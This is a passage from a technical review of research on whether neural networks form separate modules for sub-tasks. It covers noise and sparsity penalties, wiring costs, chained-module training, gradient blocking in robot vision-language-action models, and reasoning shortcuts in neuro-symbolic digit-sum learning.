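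These findings are hard to apply to the digit sum. A network that does several tasks performs one at a time, and each task has its own correct answers, whereas the digit sum needs both readers for every answer. Wu and Gu also measured only the wiring. They found the effect in networks too small to do the tasks well, so it might partly reflect incomplete learning rather than an efficient solution.

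The results also fit poorly with Bushnaq's conjecture that modularity appears when a network has too many interactions to tune. Wu and Gu found that more tasks increased modularity in small networks but not in larger ones, which is closer to the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Their experiment does not test the conjecture directly, because they did not compare each network with random networks of the same size, and their largest network had only 64 recurrent units.

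### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as separate. Suppose the right-hand reader in a digit network also receives the left digit but doesn't use it. A probe would find both digits there, which would count as weak specialisation, and path strengths would show links between the readers. But the network would still read the right digit if the left reader were removed. Béna and Goodman's result, Patil and colleagues' result for deep networks, and the success of masks on the two sums could therefore all be true of similar networks.

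The number of outputs matters too. Patil and colleagues' first task and the two sums gave each sub-calculation its own inputs and outputs, so the calculations could mix only in the layers between. In Lepori and colleagues' task, all the images pass through the same network and lead to one choice, so the inputs and outputs don't separate the calculations. The partial separation they found is therefore more surprising than the nearly complete separation of the two sums, and more relevant to whether training alone divides a task.

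Network size seems to affect different measures of modularity in opposite ways. Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their task tend to share more weights, and in their experiment with shuffled MNIST images, successive tasks began to share weights only as free ones ran out. A larger network can therefore look more modular when measured by the overlap of masks. In Béna and Goodman's networks, spare units allowed each group to recognise both digits, so a larger network looked less modular when measured by the probe. Both effects could arise because a network with spare capacity can hold a second copy of a calculation. The copy reduces overlap if it serves a different output, and reduces specialisation if it duplicates the other group's work.

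## Experiments that add noise, sparsity or wiring cost

The experiments in the previous section added nothing to training that would put a mixed network at a disadvantage. Other experiments left the network's layout just as free but added a pressure during training, such as noise in the units or a penalty for each connection. These pressures contain no information about the sub-calculations, so they need no labels for intermediate results. If ordinary training includes a similar pressure, it might produce parts for the same reason.

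### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete trained networks to compute four unrelated functions at once. Each network received four independent numbers between −2 and 2 and had to output f1(x1), f2(x2), f3(x3) and f4(x4), where each f was a randomly generated curve. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, and every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. During training, the researchers added noise to the activity h of each hidden unit, with an average of zero and a variance of

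σ²|h|ᵅ,

where σ was 0.1. If α is 0, every unit receives the same amount of noise. If α is 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as it does in some biological neurons. If α is 2, the noise is typically a tenth of the unit's activity.

Networks with α = 0 formed no modules, and neither did networks without noise. At α = 1 and α = 2, the units formed four groups, one for each function. Qian and colleagues counted the groups by comparing the incoming weights of units in the same layer, ignoring signs, and finding how many sets of units drew on separate inputs. This measures wiring, but a group with almost no links to the others can't take part in their calculations, so the gap between structure and function is less of a worry here than with a moderately high Q.

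We can work out what the noise does to the loss. If a unit's outgoing weight is w, noise of size η changes what the next unit receives by wη. The noise averages zero and differs independently between units, so noise in the last hidden layer raises the average squared error by

σ² Σ w²|h|ᵅ,

where the sum runs over that layer's outgoing weights. At α = 2, a unit with an activity of 3 and a single outgoing weight of 2 adds 0.01 × 4 × 9 = 0.36. Training with noise is therefore like training without it while paying this penalty. In earlier layers the noise passes through more nonlinear units, so the formula is only approximate. Qian and colleagues added up the same expression for every pair of neighbouring layers and called the result the weighted-activity regulariser. Networks trained with this penalty and no noise also formed four modules.

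### Why weight decay is indifferent to mixing

At α = 0 the activity drops out of the formula, leaving σ² Σ w², which is ordinary weight decay. The two-unit linear network from the discussion of breadth shows why weight decay doesn't discourage mixing. In the tidy version, one unit has outgoing weights of 1 and 0, the other has 0 and 1, and the squares add up to 2. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the four weights are 0.87, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.87, and their squares still add up to 2. No rotation changes the total, so weight decay penalizes the tidy and mixed versions equally.

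The argument is complete only for linear networks. In a ReLU network, a rotation usually changes what the network computes, so a mixed solution might need larger weights to give the same answers, and weight decay would then penalize it more. For ReLU networks, the experiment is better evidence than the argument. In it, weight decay produced no modules on the four functions.

In a linear network, noise that grows with activity can also penalize mixed and modular solutions equally. At α = 2, and with independent inputs of equal variance, each unit's penalty is proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. In the two-unit example, both sums are 1 for each unit at every angle, so the penalty doesn't change. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network to copy its four inputs under this noise, and it stayed mixed. They concluded that the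 nonlinear units and their constant terms were probably essential. The penalty also worked less well with tanh and sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, than with ReLU units.

### Activity costs and the range of the data

A ReLU unit can't output a negative number, and this gives an activity cost something to act on. Suppose x1 and x2 vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and two non-negative units have to carry both. The tidy units output x1 + 1 and x2 + 1, and their average squared activity adds up to 2.67. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, each unit carries a combination such as (x1 + x2)/√2, which can fall to −1.41, so each has to add 1.41 instead of 1. The total rises to 4.67. A unit that mixes two factors has to allow for both being at their lowest at once. The weighted-activity penalty at α = 2 rises by the same proportion, because a rotation leaves the sum of each unit's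 squared outgoing weights at 1. (The units in Qian and colleagues' networks passed on a tenth of any negative value, so the calculation fits them only roughly.)

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proved that, for non-negative units, the codes with the least activity have each unit follow at most one factor. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) extended this to statistically dependent factors. They studied a linear network that must reproduce its factors exactly, using non-negative units and as little activity and weight as possible. Their theorem gives the exact condition under which no unit in the best solution mixes factors.

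For two uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1 around an average of zero, the condition can be checked by plotting the training examples as points. The best code is unmixed if a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. A full square of data meets this condition. If we cut its four corners equally, by removing every point where |x1| + |x2| exceeds some limit c, the best code stays unmixed until c falls to about 1.41. At c = 1 the data form a diamond, and the unmixed code has a total activity of 2.33, against 1.33 for the code rotated by 45 degrees. The diamond is a square rotated by 45 degrees, so it is now better to store the sum and difference of the factors separately than the factors themselves.

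The theory's prediction therefore depends on which extreme combinations occur. For a network that has to report both digits in a pair, it predicts separate units for the two digits as long as 0 and 0, 0 and 9, 9 and 0, and 9 and 9 all appear in the data, even if matching digits are much more common. If only matching pairs appear, it predicts units that mix the two digits. However, the theory assumes perfect reproduction, and very rare combinations won't affect a network that can trade accuracy for lower activity. The prediction also doesn't carry over directly to the digit-sum task, because a network that outputs only the sum doesn't need to keep both digits.

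Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in nonlinear networks with a version of the what-and-where task. Each image had one lit pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions contained it and which of nine positions it occupied there. The hidden layer separated what from where when the network had ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights. It didn't without these constraints, which agrees with Bullinaria's claim about standard gradient descent. Removing the corners of the data (the extreme combinations of region and position) caused strong mixing, but removing the diagonal did not, even though both removals made the two factors statistically dependent.

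They also point out that separate units can be mistaken for mixed ones. They trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed a single object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find units that seemed to respond to both but were actually following the third. Their measure avoids part of this problem by calculating how much a unit's activity reveals about one factor once the others are known. Béna and Goodman's probes make no such correction, so some of the drop in specialisation they found when the two digits usually matched may be an artefact of the measurement.

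### Costs in accuracy and data

In small networks, Qian and colleagues found that raising the noise level σ made the groups more distinct but worsened the test loss, which was measured without noise. They chose σ = 0.1 as a compromise.

The need for data may be a bigger obstacle. To learn that an output doesn't depend on some input, a network needs training examples that lie close together and differ in that input. With D inputs, the number of examples required is roughly

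βD(L/Δ)ᴰ,

where L is the range of each input, Δ is the distance at which two examples count as close, and β is a constant above 1. If L/Δ is 10, and we leave out β, two inputs require 200 examples and four require 40,000. Networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty showed this exponential growth. A learner that already knew which input belonged to which output could manage with about as many examples as a single function requires. The penalty therefore doesn't provide the saving in data that Boopathy and colleagues found for networks with the right structure built in. It finds the structure only after the network has seen a great deal of data.

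In the same paper, Qian and colleagues used a final-answer loss to train networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, with only examples in which the inputs had the same sign. When the first layers were built to process the two inputs separately, most networks also gave correct answers for inputs of opposite sign, while fully connected networks didn't. Each separate part had learned the square of its input, up to a scale and a constant. These are the two distortions that the derivation for sums and products allowed, and the later layers corrected for them. Two or three out of every 20 networks learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well.

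### Penalising the size of the weights

Another way to discourage mixing is to use an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight instead of its square. The absolute sizes of the outgoing weights add up to 2.73 in the rotated linear network, compared with 2 in the tidy one. L1 also removes small weights much more effectively, because its slope stays the same as a weight shrinks toward zero, while the slope of a squared penalty shrinks in proportion to the weight. At a weight of 0.01, the slope of |w| is 1 and the slope of w² is 0.02.

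In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested L1 on five arithmetic rules. Each network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to output the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each in its own block of outputs. All five rules shared three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. The researchers trained 30 networks for each setting.

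They set each weight to zero by itself and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they then selected roughly the quarter of weights in each layer that affected its output most, leaving out any with almost no effect. When they switched off all the other weights, the network kept most of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others. This is the weaker of Csordás and colleagues' two mask tests.

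They summarised the division of labour with a score for each layer of weights. If p is the share of a weight's importance that goes to a given rule, the weight scores

(Σp² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

and the layer's score averages these, giving important weights more influence. A weight that serves all five rules equally scores 0, one that serves two rules equally scores 0.375, and one that serves a single rule scores 1. For this measurement, Shi and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, which is cheaper than removing every weight.

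Without a penalty, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277, so a typical important weight served between two and three rules. With L1 at the paper's strength 5 (a coefficient of 1 in the training loss), the median was 0.883, about what a weight would score if 95% of its importance went to one rule. The first layer changed much less, which makes sense if all the rules need some of the same early features. Doubling the strength to 10 barely changed the deepest layer's score, which was 0.874. A squared penalty (weight decay) at strength 5 gave lower scores in the deeper layers, and the extracted parts were larger and less accurate. Weight decay has therefore done little to separate parts in two kinds of experiment.

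The task's layout helps explain the strong result in the deepest layer. Each rule has its own outputs and its own term in the loss, so Bushnaq's objection doesn't apply, although the rules can still interfere through shared weights. When Shi and colleagues gave the rule ab five times its normal weight in the loss, accuracy improved on all five rules. Doing the same for a² improved accuracy on that rule but lowered the average accuracy on the others.

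Shi and colleagues also trained networks to apply the same five rules to pairs of MNIST digits. Each rule's mask again preserved that rule better than the rules it left out. This is very close to the original digit example, but the parts correspond to addition or multiplication, and the researchers didn't look for separate parts that read the left and right digits.

In a final test, they recombined the parts without retraining. To compute a(a + b), they ran the addition part, rounded its output to bits, and fed this with a into the multiplication part. They also computed a² and ab separately and added them. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both routes got at least as large a share of bits right as the full network's own output for a(a + b). Some of the full networks got as few as 78% of bits right on this rule. If errors fell independently, such a network would get all seven bits right only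 about 18% of the time. The test shows that the extracted parts compute usable functions, but training had already supplied correct answers for each rule in the same seven-bit format. One could feed the full network's outputs back into it in the same way. Recombination also worked for networks trained without the penalty, though their parts were larger.

### Penalising long connections

An L1 penalty depends on a weight's size but not on its location in the network. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every unit a position in space and penalized the size of each weight multiplied by the length of its connection. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, also swaps two units in the same layer every few hundred steps if this shortens the wiring. Swapping doesn't change the network's outputs, but gradient descent can't make the swap because it would first have to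 pass through worse arrangements. Researchers had earlier penalized connections in simulated evolution.

One task was to compute x1x4 + x2x3 and x1x4 − x2x3. The trained network contained two clearly separate modules, whereas L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network that wasn't modular and had a higher loss. Although both outputs combine the same two products, this task doesn't test the final-answer problem, because the loss still penalizes the error in each product separately. If the products have errors p and q, the outputs have errors p + q and p − q, and the squares of these add up to 2p² + 2q².

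A better test is the single output √((x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)²). Here the network developed a layer with only one active unit, which closely followed the sum under the square root. This is good evidence that a wiring cost can isolate an intermediate step even when the network is trained only on the final answer, although it doesn't show that separate parts of the network computed the two squared differences. The wiring cost also made the network less accurate. The loss on this formula rose from 0.00012 to 0.0013, while accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%.

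Visible modules don't always do separate jobs. When Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network to add numbers and output the remainder after division by 59, it formed three parallel modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. They compare this to voting, in which all three modules contribute to the same answer. Changes of about one millionth in the starting weights also noticeably altered the final connections. They tested only small problems and left open whether their training method works at larger scales.

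*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a recurrent network that learned 20 cognitive tasks, with 400 units arranged on a square grid. About 100 units did most of the computation, and units with similar functions lay close together. With an L1 penalty or no penalty, the positions of units with similar functions looked no different from random shuffles. Functional clusters can form on these tasks without a wiring cost, so this result is mainly about where the clusters are. Location doesn't affect whether a part does one sub-calculation, but grouping the part's units together makes it easier for a person to find.

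### What each pressure requires

| Pressure | What makes mixing expensive | Main requirement | Reported drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity-dependent noise or the weighted-activity penalty | Mixed units need higher activity | Units that don't level off, and a lot of data | Strong noise raises test loss |
| Activity cost | Mixed units need higher activity | Non-negative units, and data that include the extreme combinations | Some units stop responding altogether |
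| L1 penalty | Mixed units need more connections | A charge on the size of weights, not their squares | A sparse network may still be mixed |
| Wiring cost | Links between distant units cost more | Positions for units, and usually swaps | Loss rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11 on three formulas |

The weighted-activity penalty is small for a unit with small outgoing weights, so an unused unit can become active again. Qian and colleagues found that an unweighted activity penalty also separated the four functions but left some units permanently silent.

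Shi and colleagues found that L1 regularisation made weights specialise, while Qian and colleagues and Liu, Gan and Tegmark found that it produced sparse wiring without modules. Differences in measurement may explain part of this disagreement. Qian and colleagues counted groups, but their count became unstable when most connections had vanished. Shi and colleagues measured the importance of weights and did not look for groups.

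Removing connections also doesn't always separate calculations, because sharing a feature can take fewer connections than building it twice. Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network to output x1², x1² + x2² and x1² + x2² + x3². The network computed each square once and used it for every output that needed it. A sparsity or wiring-cost penalty should therefore separate two digit readers only if sharing features between them would increase the total penalty.

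### What ordinary training already contains

Weight decay is the most common penalty in ordinary training, but both the theory and the experiments suggest it does little to separate parts. ReLU units keep activations from going below zero, which an activity penalty needs in order to separate parts, but they don't penalize activity themselves.

Dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, is a better candidate. If it removes a unit of activity h with probability p, the average squared disturbance is ph², which grows with activity in the same way as noise at α = 2. At p = 0.05 this matches a σ of about 0.22, more than twice the strength that Qian and colleagues used in their main experiment. When they trained on the four functions with dropout at this rate, modular wiring appeared. So at least one ordinary technique can produce modules without a special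 penalty. But the evidence comes from one small task with separate outputs, and many networks are trained without dropout. Studies of whether modules form unaided should report whether they used dropout.

In these papers, the comparison networks trained without added noise, sparsity or wiring cost showed little separation on the four functions, the what-and-where task and the five arithmetic rules, although every task gave the sub-calculations their own outputs. This seems to conflict with the nearly complete separation that Csordás and colleagues found when networks learned two sums. The choice of measure may again explain part of the difference, since the masks used by Csordás and colleagues discard weak links that a measure of all the wiring counts. Applying those masks to the comparison networks would help to show whether noise and sparsity create the separation or mostly remove connections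 that were hiding it.

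## Experiments that train several parts at once

In the experiments below, the designer chooses the parts and varies only how they are trained. These experiments test whether the parts hamper one another during training, which is the subject of Bushnaq's objection, but they can't show whether training would have created the parts.

### A chain of copying modules

Glasmachers built a small module that receives one of ten symbols and must output the same one. The symbol passes through four hidden units, and the module outputs a probability for each of the ten symbols. The module has 94 weights and learns easily when trained alone. Glasmachers connected several of these modules in a row, each with its own random starting weights, and trained the chain to reproduce its input. The loss depended only on the last module's output.

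Training time rose about tenfold with each added module, up to four. With five modules, which have only 470 weights in total, 8 of 10 runs reached the limit of a billion gradient calculations without learning to copy all ten symbols. When the modules shared one set of weights, training time grew in a similar way and was even longer.

One likely reason is that an untrained module almost erases the differences between symbols. If its ten outputs are about equally probable, the output layer passes on a tenth of any small change it receives, and the hidden units pass on at most a quarter. Leaving aside the weights, we calculate that each module therefore shrinks a small difference at least 40-fold, and four modules shrink it more than 2.5 million-fold. Random starting weights of ordinary size offset only a little of this. The gradient shrinks by the same factors on its way back. The calculation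 doesn't predict training times, because Glasmachers trained with Adadelta, which adjusts each weight's step size to its recent gradients.

Modern networks are built to avoid this problem. *Fixup Initialization* (2019) notes that most leading image-recognition systems combine skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, with normalisation, which keeps the activity in each layer within a steady range. The copying modules had neither. But skip connections would make the copying task trivial, since a module that added nothing would copy its input. A fair repeat of the experiment with skip connections would need to give the modules a different task.

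### A digit reader under untrained modules

Glasmachers then placed the copying modules on top of an MNIST digit classifier, so that the classifier's output had to pass through them before the loss was computed. The classifier alone reaches about 99.3% accuracy after a few passes through the data. With one module on top, accuracy was still nearly 99%, but training took much longer. With two modules, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with three modules, only 1 did. With four, the network did not learn, and its weights stayed very close to their starting values.

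Some of these failures may have been slow learning. Training stopped once the validation error had not improved for 20 passes in a row, and the single-module network often failed when the limit was 10. Such a rule could easily make a chain that takes a long time to start improving look like a failure.

The control experiment bears most directly on the objection. When Glasmachers started the reader with well-tuned filters (the small patterns it looks for in an image), the filters survived training under four random modules.

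This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the gradient that reached the filters was probably too small to improve or harm them. The paper also doesn't report whether the rest of the reader stayed intact, or how well it could still identify digits with the modules removed.

### Parts that choose each other's training data

Glasmachers' second series of experiments used a simulated robot that plans five moves ahead on a small grid. One module, the world model, predicts where each move will lead and what reward it will bring. The other, the action selector, chooses the five-move plan with the highest predicted reward. There are only 1,024 possible plans, and 25 of them reach the goal.

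When the world model and the action selector learned together, 47 of 100 runs succeeded. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal. Each module learned flawlessly when trained separately, the world model from random moves and the action selector from an exact or already trained world model.

This failure came from the training data. A poor world model leads to poor plans, and a robot that only turns never visits the squares from which the world model could learn better. Bushnaq's objection doesn't explain the failure, because the world model had its own targets, which were the positions and rewards the robot encountered. Scoring each part separately therefore isn't enough if one part controls the data another part learns from.

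Glasmachers suggested training the world model first, on random moves, and then the action selector. He pointed out that random exploration is often inefficient, and he didn't claim to have a general replacement for end-to-end training.

### Up or down, several times over

The digit experiments put the parts in a chain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested parts side by side, with a rule that combines their answers. Each image contains one straight line, which slopes up or down. The network receives k images and has to output the product of their labels, where up counts as +1 and down as −1. One image network scores the k images in turn, and a second network combines the scores.

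They trained this system either end to end, using only the loss on the product, or with intermediate supervision, which added a loss for the slope of each image. With intermediate supervision, the network reached a good solution within 2,500 training steps for every k they tried. End-to-end training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps.

The labels solve only the problem of reading the signs. The second network still has to learn to multiply them, and a similar network can't always do this. In a separate experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained one to learn the parity of an unknown subset of d bits, and it did no better than guessing once d reached about 30.

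Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Gülçehre and Bengio, who got a similar result on a similar task and attributed it to local minima, points where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue instead that the gradient carries too little information for training to get started.

### How little the gradient carries

Their theorem makes this argument precise. Imagine many possible rules for labelling a single image, only one of which is correct. Fix the network's weights, calculate the gradient that each rule would produce, and see how much these gradients differ. If they are nearly identical, the gradient contains almost no information about which rule is the right one. The theorem says that the variance of the gradient across rules is at most

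G² × O(√(k log d / d))ᵏ,

where G limits how strongly the network's output depends on its weights, d is the number of pixels, and O( ) hides a constant. For images of 784 pixels, leaving out G and the constant, the bound is about 0.09 for one image, 0.017 for two, 0.004 for three and 0.001 for four.

The reason is that multiplying labels makes different rules look unrelated. If two rules agree on 55% of single images, their correlation is 0.1. On products of three images, the correlation falls to 0.1³, or 0.001, and the rules agree only 50.05% of the time. A gradient can't be sensitive to many unrelated rules at once, so its sensitivity to each one must be tiny.

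The theorem holds for any network architecture, but it assumes random Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on the sign of a weighted sum of pixels. It also fixes the weights before drawing the correct rule at random, so it describes a network that has not yet learned anything about the rule. It does not rule out that the gradient becomes useful once the readers are partly right, as in the earlier derivation for products.

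To check the real network, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio in the reader's last layer at the random starting weights. For each example, they multiplied the gradient of the network's output by the correct answer. The signal is the squared length of the average product, and the noise is how much the products vary between examples. With end-to-end training and three or more images, the ratio was so small that sampling noise and rounding errors could completely hide the signal. This closely matches the point at which training failed, though they didn't track the ratio during training.

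Noise can be a problem even when the signal is not weak. In another of their experiments, each input is linked to one good stock among k, and the other stocks rise or fall at random. One method trains the network on the results of all k stocks, and the other trains it on a label that names the good one. The two gradients are the same on average, but at the start of training, the first method's gradient has about k times the variance. With 500 stocks, the first method would have to average about 500 examples to match the precision of one labelled example. When k was large, it couldn't catch up in a reasonable time.

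### Starved parts and damaged parts

Training with a shared loss can fail a part in two ways. The part can get worse at its sub-calculation, or it can stay roughly as it was because its gradient contains too little information to improve it. Both leave the whole network performing badly, so one can't tell them apart by measuring only the final answer. Freezing a part prevents the first problem but doesn't help with the second, where the part needs either better parts to train with or its own labels.

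Both papers from 2017 found starvation, but neither is a good test for damage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started with an untrained reader, so there was no working part to harm. Glasmachers had a working part, but hardly any gradient reached it. The derivation for products predicts that a perfect part will decay while its partners perform at chance. To test this, one could train the slope reader first, put an untrained second network on top, and record the reader's own accuracy during end-to-end training.

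No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with skip connections, normalisation and current training methods. The closest recent work is in robotics, where researchers often attach an untrained part to a large trained one.

### Adding a new part to a pretrained model

Many robot controllers now start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. Researchers attach a new module that turns the model's internal activity into movements. The module starts with random weights, so its early gradients may be of little use to the pretrained model, usually called the backbone.

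Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that letting these gradients into the backbone made robots worse at following instructions. In one example, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash. They blocked the gradient from the new module and gave the backbone its own loss, predicting the same movements as a sequence of discrete symbols. An earlier controller without these changes needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Freezing the backbone instead gave 0% performance, because its existing features weren't good enough for controlling a robot.

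*Wiring Matters* (2026) reports similar damage from an added module that predicts affordances, the ways a robot can act on the objects around it. On average, robots succeeded 96.2% of the time when the researchers blocked the module's gradient and 85.5% when they let it through. The second figure is 7.6 points below that of a controller without the module. Success fell on tasks that depended on understanding the instruction but stayed at 100% on tasks that only required recognising and reaching a unique object.

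So working parts can be damaged in practice, but in these cases the new loss may barely have tested the damaged skill. If the scene alone usually reveals what the robot should do, a controller can ignore the instruction and still score well in training. Driess and colleagues suspect that such correlations between scene and action are why even their improved model sometimes ignores instructions. They also found that letting the gradient through could leave instruction-following intact if training also included ordinary image and text tasks. The damage resembles forgetting an old task more than a digit reader being pushed off its optimum by another part that works badly.

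A later experiment casts doubt on blocking the gradient as a general rule. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) independently varied whether the new module's gradient reached the backbone and whether the backbone had its own movement labels. All versions also trained on image and text tasks. The table gives the results in simulation when both parts trained together from the start. The driving score is how much of the route the car completed, and the score for the two robot-arm models is how much of the task the robot completed.

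| Test | Movement labels for the backbone | Gradient blocked | Gradient let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Driving | No | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Robot arm, π0.5 | Yes | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| Robot arm, π0.5 | No | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | Yes | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | No | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Letting the gradient through helped in every row, and it helped most when the backbone had no labels of its own. Blocking the gradient is meant to prevent damage, but without labels it also removes the backbone's only direct information about what good movements require. The driving models also had to generate verbal explanations of their decisions, and blocking the gradient gave no consistent advantage there either.

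Hancock and colleagues also tested whether the module's random start was the cause. In some driving runs, they trained the module for 100,000 steps on a frozen backbone before letting its gradient reach the backbone. If early random gradients did serious harm, this should have helped. With movement labels, the car completed 62.5% of the route, compared with 70.3% when everything trained together from the start. Without labels, the figures were 60.4% and 60.1%. The prepared versions had fewer steps of joint training, so the comparison isn't perfect. *APT* (2026), which also trained the movement module first, reports better generalisation in almost all the settings it tested.

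Hancock and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and they didn't establish what caused the differences. Their results don't refute those of Driess and colleagues, who tested real robots and looked more closely at whether the robot followed instructions.

### Training the parts separately

If parts hamper each other, an obvious fix is to train them one at a time. This works if we can specify in advance what each part should pass to the next. Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, split an image classifier into two modules. They trained the first to keep images of different classes apart, froze it, and then trained the second, so no gradient passed between them. They proved that under certain conditions this finds the same minimum of the loss as training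 both together. Its accuracy compared well with end-to-end training on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The second module needed very few labels, reaching 94.88% on CIFAR-10 with ten labelled images and 94.93% with all 50,000. However, the first module had already been trained using information about which images belonged to different classes.

Training parts separately can fail badly without a good target for the boundary between them. *ZeroGraph* (2026) describes training blocks of the language model GPT-2 Large separately. Each block did well on its own loss, but the assembled model predicted only 5.74% of tokens correctly, compared with 34.89% for a model trained as a whole.

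The order of training can also do lasting harm. *SCAP* (2026) analyses a simplified robot controller in which part of the answer is the product of a visual input and a language input. If the controller first trains on only one of these inputs, it can shut the gate that lets them interact, and later training on both can't reopen it. The movement module in *SCAP* therefore starts training with random parts of both inputs hidden, so that it doesn't learn to ignore either one.

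Separate training has one advantage that doesn't appear in the training score. *Reachability Is Not Generalization* (2026) studied networks that recognise actions on an assembly line by naming a verb and an object. Networks that shared one image encoder were about as accurate as separate ones on familiar combinations, with differences between −1.9 and +1.8 percentage points. On new combinations, the shared networks lost more accuracy, probably because they had come to rely on which verbs and objects usually occur together. The two digit readers went wrong in the same way in the earlier calculation with matching pairs.

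## Rewarding the intermediate results

A network that had failed to learn from the final answer alone learned once it was given labels for the slope of each line. McDougall similarly suggested rewarding the digit-sum network for recognising each digit. Such labels can help a network get its sub-answers right, but it is less clear that they lead it to compute each sub-answer in a separate part of the network.

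### A loss for each sub-answer

Suppose two readers output f and g, the correct digits are f* and g*, and a fixed rule adds the outputs. A combined loss is

½(f + g − f* − g*)² + ½μ(f − f*)² + ½μ(g − g*)²,

where μ sets how much the sub-answers count. For a weight w in the left reader, the rate of change is

[(f + g − f* − g*) + μ(f − f*)] × ∂f/∂w.

The first term in the brackets is the error of the sum, which both readers share. The second is the left reader's own error. If the readers output 3 and 4 for a 3 and a 5, the first term pushes the left reader's output up even though it is correct. The second term is zero at first, but pulls the output back once it moves away from 3. An error in one reader can therefore still shift the other away from a correct output, but not as far as it would without the second term.

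By our calculation, if g stays 3 too high on every input, f settles 3 too low without the added losses. With them, f settles 1.5 too low at μ = 1 and 0.3 too low at μ = 9. If g can also learn, both errors go to zero, because the added losses penalize opposite errors in the two readers even when those errors cancel. The leftover offset from the earlier derivation therefore disappears.

The added losses matter more when the network multiplies its sub-answers. A part with four partners that are each right 60% of the time received a signal of only 0.0016 from the final answer. Its own loss adds a signal of strength μ that doesn't pass through the partners at all. The added loss also protects a part that already works. If a perfect part has one fixed partner that is right with probability p, its scale settles at

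(2p − 1 + μ) / (1 + μ).

For a partner that guesses, this is zero without the added loss and one half at μ = 1.

These results assume that the readers have separate weights. If they share weights, the losses for the two digits can conflict, just as two sub-calculations can under a final-answer loss.

### What the sums determine

If correct sums already forced the readers to be correct, sub-labels would only speed up training. In one arrangement they do. Suppose a single reader d handles both images and the adder is fixed. A network that gets every sum right satisfies

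d(a) + d(b) = a + b

for all pairs of digits. When both images show the same digit, this becomes 2d(a) = 2a, so d(a) = a. The ten matching pairs are enough to determine the whole reader.

With a separate reader for each image, the left reader could add a constant to every digit and the right reader could subtract it. If both can output only the digits 0 to 9, the constant must be zero, because otherwise one of them would output a negative number for a 0.

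The training set also needs enough different pairs. If the only pairs were 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, a shared reader could read 1 as 2, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and both sums would be right. Adding the pair 1 and 3 would expose the mistake. When the answer is a product, even training on every pair may not be enough. In the task with two arrows, a shared reader that reads every arrow backwards always gives the correct answer, because the two reversals cancel.

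If the network learns the adder as well, any of the 3,628,800 possible relabellings of the digits fits the data. The reader could output 7 for every 3, provided the adder learned to treat a 7 as a 3. This makes the outputs harder to interpret and the reader harder to reuse elsewhere, but the network still has a part that recognises digits.

The problem is worse when the network receives both images together and has to output two digits for a fixed adder to sum. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that outputs 8 and 2 for all nine pairs of digits that add up to 10. The sum is always right, but the digits needn't be the ones in the images. The network has computed the sum first and then split it into two digits, so it contains no digit reader.

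Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes them with a relabelling α of the sub-answers c that leaves the final answer unchanged:

β(α(c)) = β(c),

where β is the rule that combines the sub-answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for counting them. Applied to a network that sees both digits at once, it gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways to fill in the two digits that get all the sums right. Only one of these reads both digits correctly.

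### How often training finds a shortcut

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network's sub-answers using a rule the designer supplies. One was DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. For the digit sum, it assigns a probability to each possible digit and adds the probabilities of all pairs that give the labelled sum.

The readers still depend on each other in this calculation. Suppose the label is 8 and the right reader gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1. Training then pushes the left reader towards 3 nine times as hard as towards 4. If the right reader had those two probabilities the wrong way round, training would push the left reader mainly towards 4. Only the sums 0 and 18 reveal both digits outright. They could give a shared reader a start, because once it recognises a 0, the label of any pair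 containing a 0 is the other digit.

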